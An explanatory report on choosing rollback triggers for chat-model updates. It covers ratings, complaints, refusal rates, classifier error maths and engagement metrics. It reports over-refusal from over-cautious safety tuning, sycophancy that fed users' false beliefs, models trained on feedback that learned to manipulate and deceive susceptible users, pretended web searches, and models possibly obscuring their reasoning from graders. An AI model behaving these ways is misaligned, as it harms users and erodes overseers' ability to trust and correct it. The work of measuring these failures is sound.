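After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback as a whole can favour agreeable answers. People press thumbs-up because an answer is right, but also because it flatters them or they are saying goodnight. A thumbs-down is less ambiguous, and a reviewer can read the specific reply that received it.

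Retention data doesn't show whether thumbs-down is a better rollback trigger than thumbs-up. On Meta AI, people whose thumbs-down ratio was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week, while those whose thumbs-up ratio was ten points higher had 5% higher odds. Because these effects are similar in size, and people may return to a chatbot that is bad for them, the argument for thumbs-down depends on what people mean by it.

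Thumbs-down ratings can still mislead, because a user may give one when the model corrects them or declines a dangerous request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied whether refusals affected written feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, and the rate was about the same whether the user's next message was positive, negative or chosen at random. This suggests that refusals explain little of the negative feedback in ordinary use, although an update that refuses far more often could change that. A jump in thumbs-down ratings is a good reason for somebody to read the replies urgently before deciding on a rollback.

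A rise in thumbs-up ratings should not clear an update. When Han and colleagues trained a model hard for Love reactions, it earned 28% more of them while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. In all three groups, the share of thumbs-up was above the average for rated conversations. The pattern held across subject areas, so it was not simply due to users rating more generously when they discuss relationships. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the data don't show that users preferred the risky one. Even so, a company could release a model with more of these conversations and see its ratings improve.

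Han and colleagues recommend using predicted Love reactions to block bad releases. Across ten versions of their chat model, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes they later saw in A/B tests. They would combine this check with others for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly measure a positive tone. It could catch a model that had unexpectedly become cold, but it could also block one that the company had deliberately made less flattering.

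### Feedback inside the conversation

People also react in their next message, by rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake or saying thanks, and a company can look for these reactions even when nobody presses a rating button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found expressions of sentiment in about 8% of developers' conversations with an AI assistant, and recommends them more as a way to find examples than as a comprehensive metric. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, though very little of it was positive.

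Finding this feedback automatically is harder. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but some of the messages are inherently hard to judge. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of a large study of ChatGPT use, points out that human annotators barely agreed on the quality of an interaction, with agreement of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on the easier question of whether a message contained feedback.

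Mouse movements and gaze can also give clues to users' preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both as 59 paid workers read chatbot replies, using webcams to track gaze. With these signals, a model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, up from 55% without them. The gain is modest, and few users would welcome this kind of tracking at home.

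Researchers disagree about how closely users' written feedback tracks the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues used complaints to produce better answers for training, which led to gains on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good and the automated judges are at fault. They asked two models to improve 1,000 real replies that users had criticised, with and without the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the criticism and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed it in 26% of cases without the criticism and 53% with it.

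They then picked out the cases where only the version written with the user's criticism had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge preferred the fixed version in just 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If these figures are right, a company can't replace its users' feedback with an automated grader, because the grader would miss many of the faults that users notice. But the figures depend on another automated judgement, of whether a revision had fixed the problem, and this agreed poorly with human reviewers on the real conversations (0.24 on the same scale). It agreed much better (0.81) in a separate test where the researchers had planted the errors themselves. The AI judge also did better in that test, preferring the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller.

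Much of the criticism also reflected individual users' preferences. An automated filter kept only 47.9% of it as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included cases like a user asking for a pasta recipe and only later mentioning that it should be vegan. In an A/B test, such remarks should be about equally common in both arms, so they make a real difference harder to detect without favouring either model.

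For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model found some failure in 63% of them. Of the failed conversations, 79% contained no overt sign from the user of a problem, 12% had a visible failure, and 9% were mixed.

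The 79% share of failures that were invisible partly reflects how people used the service. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the new failures were also invisible, but that means little because there were no users to react to the new answers.

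An update can change the share of failures that users report. If that share stayed constant, even a low one would not matter much, because twice as many failures would produce twice as many complaints. But suppose a model fails in 100 of every 1,000 conversations and users complain about 12 of those failures. Its successor fails in 150, but its mistakes are more plausible and users complain about only nine, so complaints fall by a quarter even though failures have risen by half.

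### Counting complaints

Complaints reach a company as support tickets, in-app reports and public posts. In-app reports are the most useful for a rollback trigger, because the company can record which model wrote the reply the user is complaining about. A support ticket may describe a problem from last week without naming a model. Public posts are often the earliest warning, but the company usually can't tell whether the author was in the test or the control arm, and one popular post can prompt hundreds of others.

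Raw complaint totals are misleading during a staged rollout. When an update goes from 5% to 20% of users, complaints from people on the new model should roughly quadruple even if it is exactly as good as the old one. The company should instead compare the number of people who complain per 100,000 active users on each model. Counting people rather than messages keeps one customer's repeated complaints from inflating the rate.

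The next step is to sort complaints by type, such as wrong answers, refusals, tone, lost features and slow replies, because the total can hide a fault that affects only one type of use. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to where failures occur. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often spot a mistake and are inclined to object. Ten complaints about code may therefore indicate fewer failures than ten about medical advice.

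Some complaints are about a new fault and others are about losing something familiar. To tell them apart, a company can run the disputed prompt on both models and ask reviewers to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. It can also look at people who joined after the test began. They weren't used to the old model, so if new users on the update complain more than new users in the control arm, dislike of change is unlikely to be the reason. Waiting to see whether the anger fades is less useful, because a real fault would keep doing harm in the meantime and the unhappiest users might leave.

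### Grief after an update

The Harvard study of Reddit posts, which found more negativity in ChatGPT forums after GPT-5, also covered Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reports that companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

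The researchers sorted posts into positive, neutral and negative, and recorded each post's main emotion and any mention of loss or mental health. Boles reports that the share of Replika posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38%, a bigger increase than after GPT-5. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also used words related to mental health, such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though these words don't establish a diagnosis.

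Complaints can therefore rise steeply after a change that makes no answer less accurate or more dangerous, and even after one meant to protect people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) lists safety interventions among the events that leave users grieving. A trigger based on the number of complaints would have reversed the Replika update and restored the feature that had worried the regulator.

The users' distress still mattered, even though the companion's other replies had not become worse. In March 2023 Luka let people who had joined before February go back to their original companions. This reversed the update only for people who had lost something, although it also restored the sexual content for them. A company facing this kind of complaint can consider giving existing users notice, a transition period or continued access before it withdraws the update from everyone.

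### Harms that nobody reports

Some users are harmed without knowing it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that tended to endorse their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot but rated both as about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a small gap in the ratings. The result is still a bad sign for any trigger based on satisfaction, because these students had used both chatbots, while most users have nothing to compare theirs with.

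Users who notice flattery often do so by testing for it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. Some users had proposed deliberately weak business ideas to test the chatbot, and others had asked a rival chatbot the same question. Some people coping with trauma or isolation valued the affirmation. The same behaviour may therefore lead some users to complain and others to give a thumbs-up.

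In the most worrying cases, a person is both harmed and pleased. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. These conversations had more thumbs-up than average, and most of the users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Ratings were well below average, however, when people had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets the message a month later has probably forgotten giving a thumbs-up, which stays in the company's data.

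Ratings can also miss harms to people who never use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused, and the people those answers might harm had no reply to rate. Similarly, if Claude calls a user's partner "toxic" or "abusive" after hearing one side of an argument, the partner has no reply to rate. If the user then ends the relationship, the partner may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

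## What can refusal rates and safety-classifier hits show?

A company can check the model's responses for harms that nobody reports. It can count refusals and safety-classifier hits, but a refusal rate includes both good and bad refusals, and most of a classifier's hits can be false when the failure it detects is rare.

### Reading a refusal rate

A fall in refusals is as ambiguous as a rise. The model may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may now help people do dangerous things. The overall rate can also stay the same while the model refuses more harmless requests and complies with more harmful ones.

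Suppose users make 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and a model should refuse only those. The old model refuses 900 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones, or 2,880 in all. The update refuses 700 harmful requests and 2,180 harmless ones, also 2,880 in all. Both models have a refusal rate of 2.88%, but the update answers three times as many harmful requests and refuses 200 more harmless ones.

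The refusal rate also depends on what users ask for. If harmful requests doubled to 2,000 and the old model behaved exactly as before, refusals would rise by 31%. A control arm corrects for most of this, but it can't separate good refusals from bad ones. To do that, the company has to measure the rate separately for harmful and harmless requests, and preferably for each subject as well, since an update may make the model overcautious only about medicine or crime fiction.

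Graders should label a request as dangerous or harmless based on the request alone. If they also see the reply, a firm refusal may make them more likely to label a harmless request as dangerous, and the false refusal would then not be counted.

Another option is to give both models the same saved requests offline, which removes differences in what users ask for. This takes a large set of requests, because chat models choose their words partly at random. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found many cases where the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one, and used them to estimate how refusals affect users of 15 chat models. In seven of the 13 comparisons that were precise enough to judge, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one the estimated effect was an increase, which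 Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

Retries can distort a refusal rate. Someone who rephrases a refused request four times can add five refusals to the total, while someone who gives up after the first refusal adds one. Counting only the first reply in each conversation, or the number of users refused at least once, avoids this.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start of a reply. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies models that decline harmless requests when the user sounds emotional, uses this method but reports that it wrongly counts replies that apologise and then answer the request, and misses replies that sympathise with the user but never answer. The measured rate would therefore be too high for an update that apologises more before answering,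 and too low for one that evades requests.

A language model can judge refusals by their meaning instead, but different judges give different results. Kireyev's two automated judges disagreed on 11% of first replies. A company that changed judges during a rollout could easily measure a bigger shift in refusal rate than the update had caused.

False refusal rates can vary widely between versions of a model, as Meta's work on its AI characters shows. For each of 15 versions, Nie and colleagues generated replies to selected prompts and used automated checks to find unnecessary refusals. On prompts from internal testing, the rate rose above 30% in versions five and six, before the public launch, and settled at around 20% by version 15. On prompts from user traffic, it fell from over 20% to under 5%, with some temporary rises. Nie and colleagues attribute the peaks to over-cautious safety tuning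 that later versions corrected.

So by the end, Meta had a false refusal rate of about 20% on the internal prompts and under 5% on the user prompts. Staff and paid testers presumably push a model harder than most users do, and Meta appears to have scored the two sets by different methods. A trigger set at 10% would have fired for every recent version on the internal prompts but for none on the user prompts. The threshold has to be based on the control arm's rate on the same prompts, scored in the same way.

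Some refusals come from separate filters rather than the model. Meta's product uses such filters to reject unsafe prompts and replies, and other companies have similar systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, refused 0.38% of production traffic, enough to limit its usefulness. A company should record whether the model or a filter refused each request, because returning to the old model won't fix an overactive filter.

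Refusals also affect safety-classifier hits. A model that refused everything would produce almost no harmful replies, so its classifier results would look excellent. A company therefore needs to check false refusals whenever classifier hits fall.

### What a classifier hit measures

A rollback trigger should normally use safety-classifier hits on the model's replies, because hits on users' messages show what people asked for, not how the model responded. After a widely reported poisoning, for example, thousands of people might ask a chatbot about poisons. Hits on their messages would jump even if the model handled every question well.

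Replies are harder to classify than user messages. *SingGuard* (2026), which tests safety classifiers on each separately, points out that a reply classifier must also recognise harmful help, signs of agreement and specialist jargon. It usually needs the rest of the conversation too, because "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The graders that Williams and colleagues used on ChatGPT conversations labelled only the final reply in each.

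Classifier hits on users' messages are still useful in an A/B test. Random assignment means the two groups should start out asking for much the same things. If people using the new model later send more messages that suggest delusional thinking than the other group does, the model may be encouraging it.

### Why most hits can be false

A classifier's recall is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Its precision is the share of its hits that are real failures, and this depends heavily on how common the failure is.

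Suppose a model produces 5 failures of some kind in every 100,000 replies, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On average, it flags 4.5 of the failures and about 100 harmless replies, so only about 4% of its hits are real failures. If an update doubles the true failure rate, the classifier flags 9 failures and still about 100 harmless replies. Total hits rise from about 104 to 109, an increase of only about 4%.

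The same classifier would measure a common failure very well. If 1% of replies were bad, it would flag 900 real failures and 99 harmless replies, a precision of 90%.

A company that knows the classifier's error rates can try to work backwards from the hits. The hit rate is the sum of two parts: recall times the true rate, and the false-positive rate times the share of replies that are harmless. Solving for the true rate gives:

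true rate = (hit rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from disease screening. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe its use at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of content to estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. The formula works only if recall is higher than the false-positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two were equal, the classifier would flag harmless and harmful replies at the same rate, so its hits would give no information about how many replies were harmful.

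In the example, the hit rate is 0.1045%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct failure rate, 5 per 100,000. But the correction works only if the company knows the false-positive rate almost perfectly. If the real figure is 0.11% and the company still uses 0.1%, the formula gives 16 failures per 100,000, more than three times the true rate. If the real figure is 0.09%, the formula gives minus 6, which is impossible. It is hard to measure the false-positive rate that precisely. A check of 10,000 harmless replies would turn up about ten false hits on average, and chance could easily make it six or fourteen.

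Errors in recall matter much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the true rate would be only about an eighth higher than the company's estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts to keep false positives low, as long as recall stays acceptable. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example it is 96% of the measured rate, which is far too high for the correction to be reliable.

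A control arm helps here. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, the false hits cancel out on average, leaving a difference of 4.5 real hits per 100,000 replies. But with 100,000 replies in each arm, chance alone will often make the number of false hits differ by more than that.

Low recall causes a different problem, because a hit rate near zero is then very weak evidence of the true failure rate and can't show that an update is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged the work of AI agents handling transactions for customers, and put its recall at about 20% of failure types. On one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects.

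### Adding a stricter review

Companies can recover much of the lost signal by checking the hits again. A fast classifier that needs little compute scans every reply, and a slower model or a trained person examines the few it flags. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement, in which small classifiers choose which content a slower reasoning model assesses.

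The table continues the example, with all figures per 100,000 replies. It assumes the stricter review confirms 90% of the real failures sent to it, and it shows two possible error rates for the harmless replies.

| | Old model | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 5 | 10 | +100% |
| First-stage hits | 104.5 | 109 | +4% |
| Confirmed hits, if the review wrongly confirms 10% of harmless replies | 14 | 18 | +29% |
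| Confirmed hits, if it wrongly confirms 1% | 5 | 9 | +80% |

The review only has to examine about one reply in a thousand, so the company can afford a much more expensive method. The 1% figure may be too low, because the harmless replies that reach this stage are ones the classifier already flagged by mistake. But even a reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of them makes the doubling much easier to see.

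Modern graders can have very low false-positive rates. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning as a grader, and it flagged only 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for mishandling mental health. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. A company could also run a grader like this directly on a random sample of replies, although the sample would have to be large to contain many failures.

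A second review cannot find failures that the first classifier missed. In the example, the two stages together confirm only 81% of real failures. The first stage should therefore flag borderline replies too, since the second can apply a stricter standard. The company also needs to review some replies that the classifier did not flag. A purely random sample would waste reviewers' time because almost all of these replies are harmless. Pinterest samples more heavily from items with high risk scores, then corrects for this by giving items that were more likely to be chosen less weight in the estimate. At the same labelling budget, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 without biasing the estimate.

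When an alert goes off at Pinterest, the system labels the same sample again and sends the most influential positives to experts before anyone accepts the rise as genuine. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect because, when violations are rare, labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up. A company could run the same checks between an alarm and a rollback of a chat model, though how long it can wait depends on how severe the harm is.

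Pinterest's experts usually find that wrongly flagged items are borderline, so a rise in false positives can still mean a worse experience for users. If a chat model starts producing many nearly unacceptable replies, the change is worth investigating even if reviewers clear each one.

Expensive labels from a language model can also improve estimates based on cheaper classifier scores. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest groups content by classifier score and uses a language model's labels to estimate what share of each group belongs to the category. Pinterest can then estimate the category's rate in any A/B test from the scores alone. In about 300 audits, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. Daily comparisons of the test arms could detect relative changes of 2 to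 5%. However, the two categories in the published case studies were common, at roughly 1 to 4% of views, and the method would have much more trouble with a failure that occurs five times in 100,000.

In one of the audits, Pinterest tested a filter that removed content with high scores in one category. A method that relied on the same score estimated that content in that category had fallen by 27%, while the estimate from the language model's labels was 19%. The two estimates were uncertain, and both showed a real reduction, but using the same score for the filter and the estimate may have made the filter look better than it was. A chat model that has learned to avoid a particular classifier's hits could look safer than it is for a similar reason, so the stricter review should use a grader that played no part in training.

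### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares came to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

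These figures describe the people using ChatGPT, not the quality of its replies. Many of them would have been unwell anyway, and the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT helped or harmed. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% would not be a reason on its own to withdraw a model.

OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. It also acknowledged the trade-off between precision and recall: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

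Even a low false-positive rate can inflate estimates of rare events. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A false-positive rate of 0.005% would account for half of those messages. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how many were flagged correctly.

Figures on the model's replies are more useful for deciding on a rollback. OpenAI estimated that the 3 October update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in challenging conversations about mental health, 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These estimates compare live traffic on the update with the 15 August version.

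OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an even larger gain in an offline mental health test, where the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%, so failures fell by about 90%. This may exceed the 65% fall seen in live traffic partly because OpenAI focused the test on cases where its existing models were doing badly. Some of those bad replies will have been due to chance, and the same model would have done better on a second attempt. A test built from the old model's mistakes therefore tends to favour the update. A company deciding on a rollback should also include requests that the old model handled well in its tests.

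Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They still detected a large improvement, finding 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. But they could miss a small decline, especially if one clinician reviews the old model's replies and another with different standards reviews the update's. Each reviewer should therefore judge replies from both models, again blind, and several reviewers should judge the most serious cases.

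### When the classifier changes, or the model's style does

A comparison between two models assumes that the classifier treats them alike. A change to the classifier is the simplest way this assumption can fail. If a new version raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, it adds about 20 false hits per 100,000 replies, more than four times as many hits as the doubling of real failures adds in the example. Changes to the written policy or the grader's prompt can also break the assumption, as can an outside supplier's update to the language model that does the grading.

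After changing its graders, OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's scores on one set of safety tests so that they would be comparable with GPT-5.4's. It also ran its emotional reliance and mental health tests on the August version of GPT-5, which was released before those tests existed. During a rollout, a company should use the same version of the classifier for both arms. If it has to change the classifier, it should rescore the saved replies from both models.

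A clerical mistake can also spoil a baseline. Williams and colleagues at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when the measured rate was 267.7. Anyone using the wrong figure as a baseline would have seen the rate more than triple, even though the model had not changed.

A change in writing style, such as more apologies or more citations, could change the hit rate even when the content and the classifier stay the same. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models as safety judges on replies whose style had been altered but not their substance, for example by putting an apology in front, citing a fake authority or making the text longer. The judges were not robust to these changes.

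Suppose an update's failures are more politely worded, so the classifier's recall falls from 90% to 45%. If the true failure rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the classifier flags 4.5 real failures per 100,000 for both the old and new models, and the comparison shows no difference.

An LLM judge can grade one model's answers much more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. Fiedler measured each judge's recall minus its false-positive rate, which is also the divisor in the correction formula. This is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's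 cases it ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large enough difference between the models, the correction made the comparison less accurate than using the raw counts.

These judges were marking answers right or wrong, and a safety classifier may be more consistent. But a company can't assume that, and should measure the classifier's error rates separately on each model's replies. There will be few real failures from a new model in the first days of a rollout, so the company could have the new model rewrite known failures in its own style and check how many the classifier still catches.

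Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues gave their grader the full reasoning when looking for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user about tool use. They warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. Hits for deception could then fall because the grader has less evidence, even if the model is no more honest.

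### Long conversations and less-tested languages

A classifier with high average accuracy can still work badly on some conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested classifiers on conversations with many turns and scored them by the probability that they rank a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On computer-generated conversations, the classifiers scored close to 1. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. A company that tested only on computer-generated conversations would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

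The model's own behaviour may also get worse as a conversation goes on. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how chat models talk to children and found that, over many turns, the weaker models often declined more in emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries than in content safety. A classifier that looks only for forbidden content could miss most of this decline. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability for its latest models on a difficult set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but that result covers only one kind of harm. Splitting classifier hits by conversation length would show whether an update fails mainly after the first hour. The grader also needs to see enough of the earlier conversation to notice a gradual change.

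Classifier accuracy also varies by language. *SingGuard* reports that many classifiers miss unsafe messages in languages other than English. They may still have high precision, because the few messages they do flag are obvious. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 on one multilingual set of prompts but 0.52 on a harder set of real toxic prompts. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers in African languages, found that English results overstate how well the classifiers work in other languages.

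Classifier hit rates can mislead a company that starts a rollout in one country, because the classifier may catch fewer failures in some languages than in others. If it catches 90% of failures in English and 30% in Swahili, a model that fails equally often in both will get a third as many hits in Swahili, ignoring false hits. Comparing the two arms within each language guards against a shift in the mix of users, but the classifier will still miss most of the Swahili failures. In languages where nobody has measured recall, a low hit rate should not count as evidence that the update is safe.

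### Failures that no classifier covers

A classifier finds only the kind of failure its developers built it to find. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5, it had not yet built its mental health test, so no trigger based on its existing tests would have directly measured the model's weakness in that area.

Calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that began with GPT-5.1, was another such gap. Williams and colleagues later tested whether they could have found it before release. They took real conversations from an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit that looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found the problem. This is encouraging, but the test covered one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

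A company can run the same kind of open-ended audit on live replies, looking for any behavior that is new in the update compared with the control arm, not just items on a fixed list. If an audit or a run of complaints uncovers a previously unknown failure, the company can write a grader for it and score the saved replies from both models. This shows whether the update caused the failure or the old model had it too, in which case a rollback would not help.

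## Can engagement and retention reward a harmful change?

A company can measure engagement and retention without graders or user complaints, because its ordinary logs record who came back and how much they wrote. These logs cover every user in both arms of an A/B test, including the many who never press a rating button. But some harmful changes raise these metrics. A model that flatters its users, or makes it awkward for them to leave, can win the test because of behaviour that should have prevented its release.

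### How agreement wins a test

People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and the agreement makes them more likely to come back. A company that chooses updates by how many people come back will therefore choose the more agreeable model.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the first two steps with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with that verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives the model's instructions,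 which were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. On average, they also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair the conflict was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, and 50% after the agreeable one.

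The same replies therefore made people behave worse and more eager to return. But these were stated intentions after a single conversation, and a 13% higher rating on a seven-point scale does not mean that 13% more people would come back. The comparison in the live chat was also lopsided because the other model was instructed to find the user at fault, and some participants may have disliked being scolded. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Two real versions of a chat model would differ much less than these two did, so the effect on return rates should be smaller.

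The best-documented case of the third step is OpenAI's HH candidate, which launched in April 2025 after test users returned to it more often. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already described the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. These results come from simulated users and models that are small by today's standards. Researchers have since worked out more precisely when such training increases sycophancy.

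Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward signal comes from a reward model, which the developer has trained to predict people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chat model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects it. Roughly speaking, training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies score higher than corrections, and less common if they score lower. In the idealised training that the paper studies, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

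old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the developer optimises. If every agreeing reply scores 1, every correction scores 0 and β is 1, a model that agreed 40% of the time will now agree 64% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will rise to 2.7%. So a model that almost always corrected the mistake before training is much less exposed.

Whether agreement becomes more common depends only on average scores when optimisation is gentle, but when it is strong, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. Agreement may not become more common even when annotators usually prefer it, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

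Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others.

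A company does something similar when it tests several candidate updates and launches the one with the highest return rate. The theory is about replies, not whole models, but the same logic should apply. If the more flattering candidates tend to have higher return rates, testing more candidates will tend to make the launched model more flattering, but not if flattery and return rates are unrelated.

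How much people prefer agreement is still disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a Meta study, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These results count against the idea that people reward flattery whatever the subject.

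One of the study's results is less reassuring and comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on replies to their own prompts. The gap there was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship. For the same kind of claim, the gap was minus 2.3 points in the collection with the smallest overall gap, where annotators from five countries made the choices. Chatbot Arena's voters resemble a product's users more closely than annotators do, and Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts. However, the two replies on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more validating reply may also have been better in other ways.

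Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An update that improves a chatbot's memory could therefore make it both more useful and more sycophantic, and either change might bring people back. Offline tests without a user profile would miss the increase in sycophancy.

### What Meta's A/B tests counted

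Meta has published an unusually full record of training a chat model for engagement. Nie and colleagues report A/B tests of eight versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, all after the public launch in July 2024. Meta typically served the new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, then compared the two groups over seven days.

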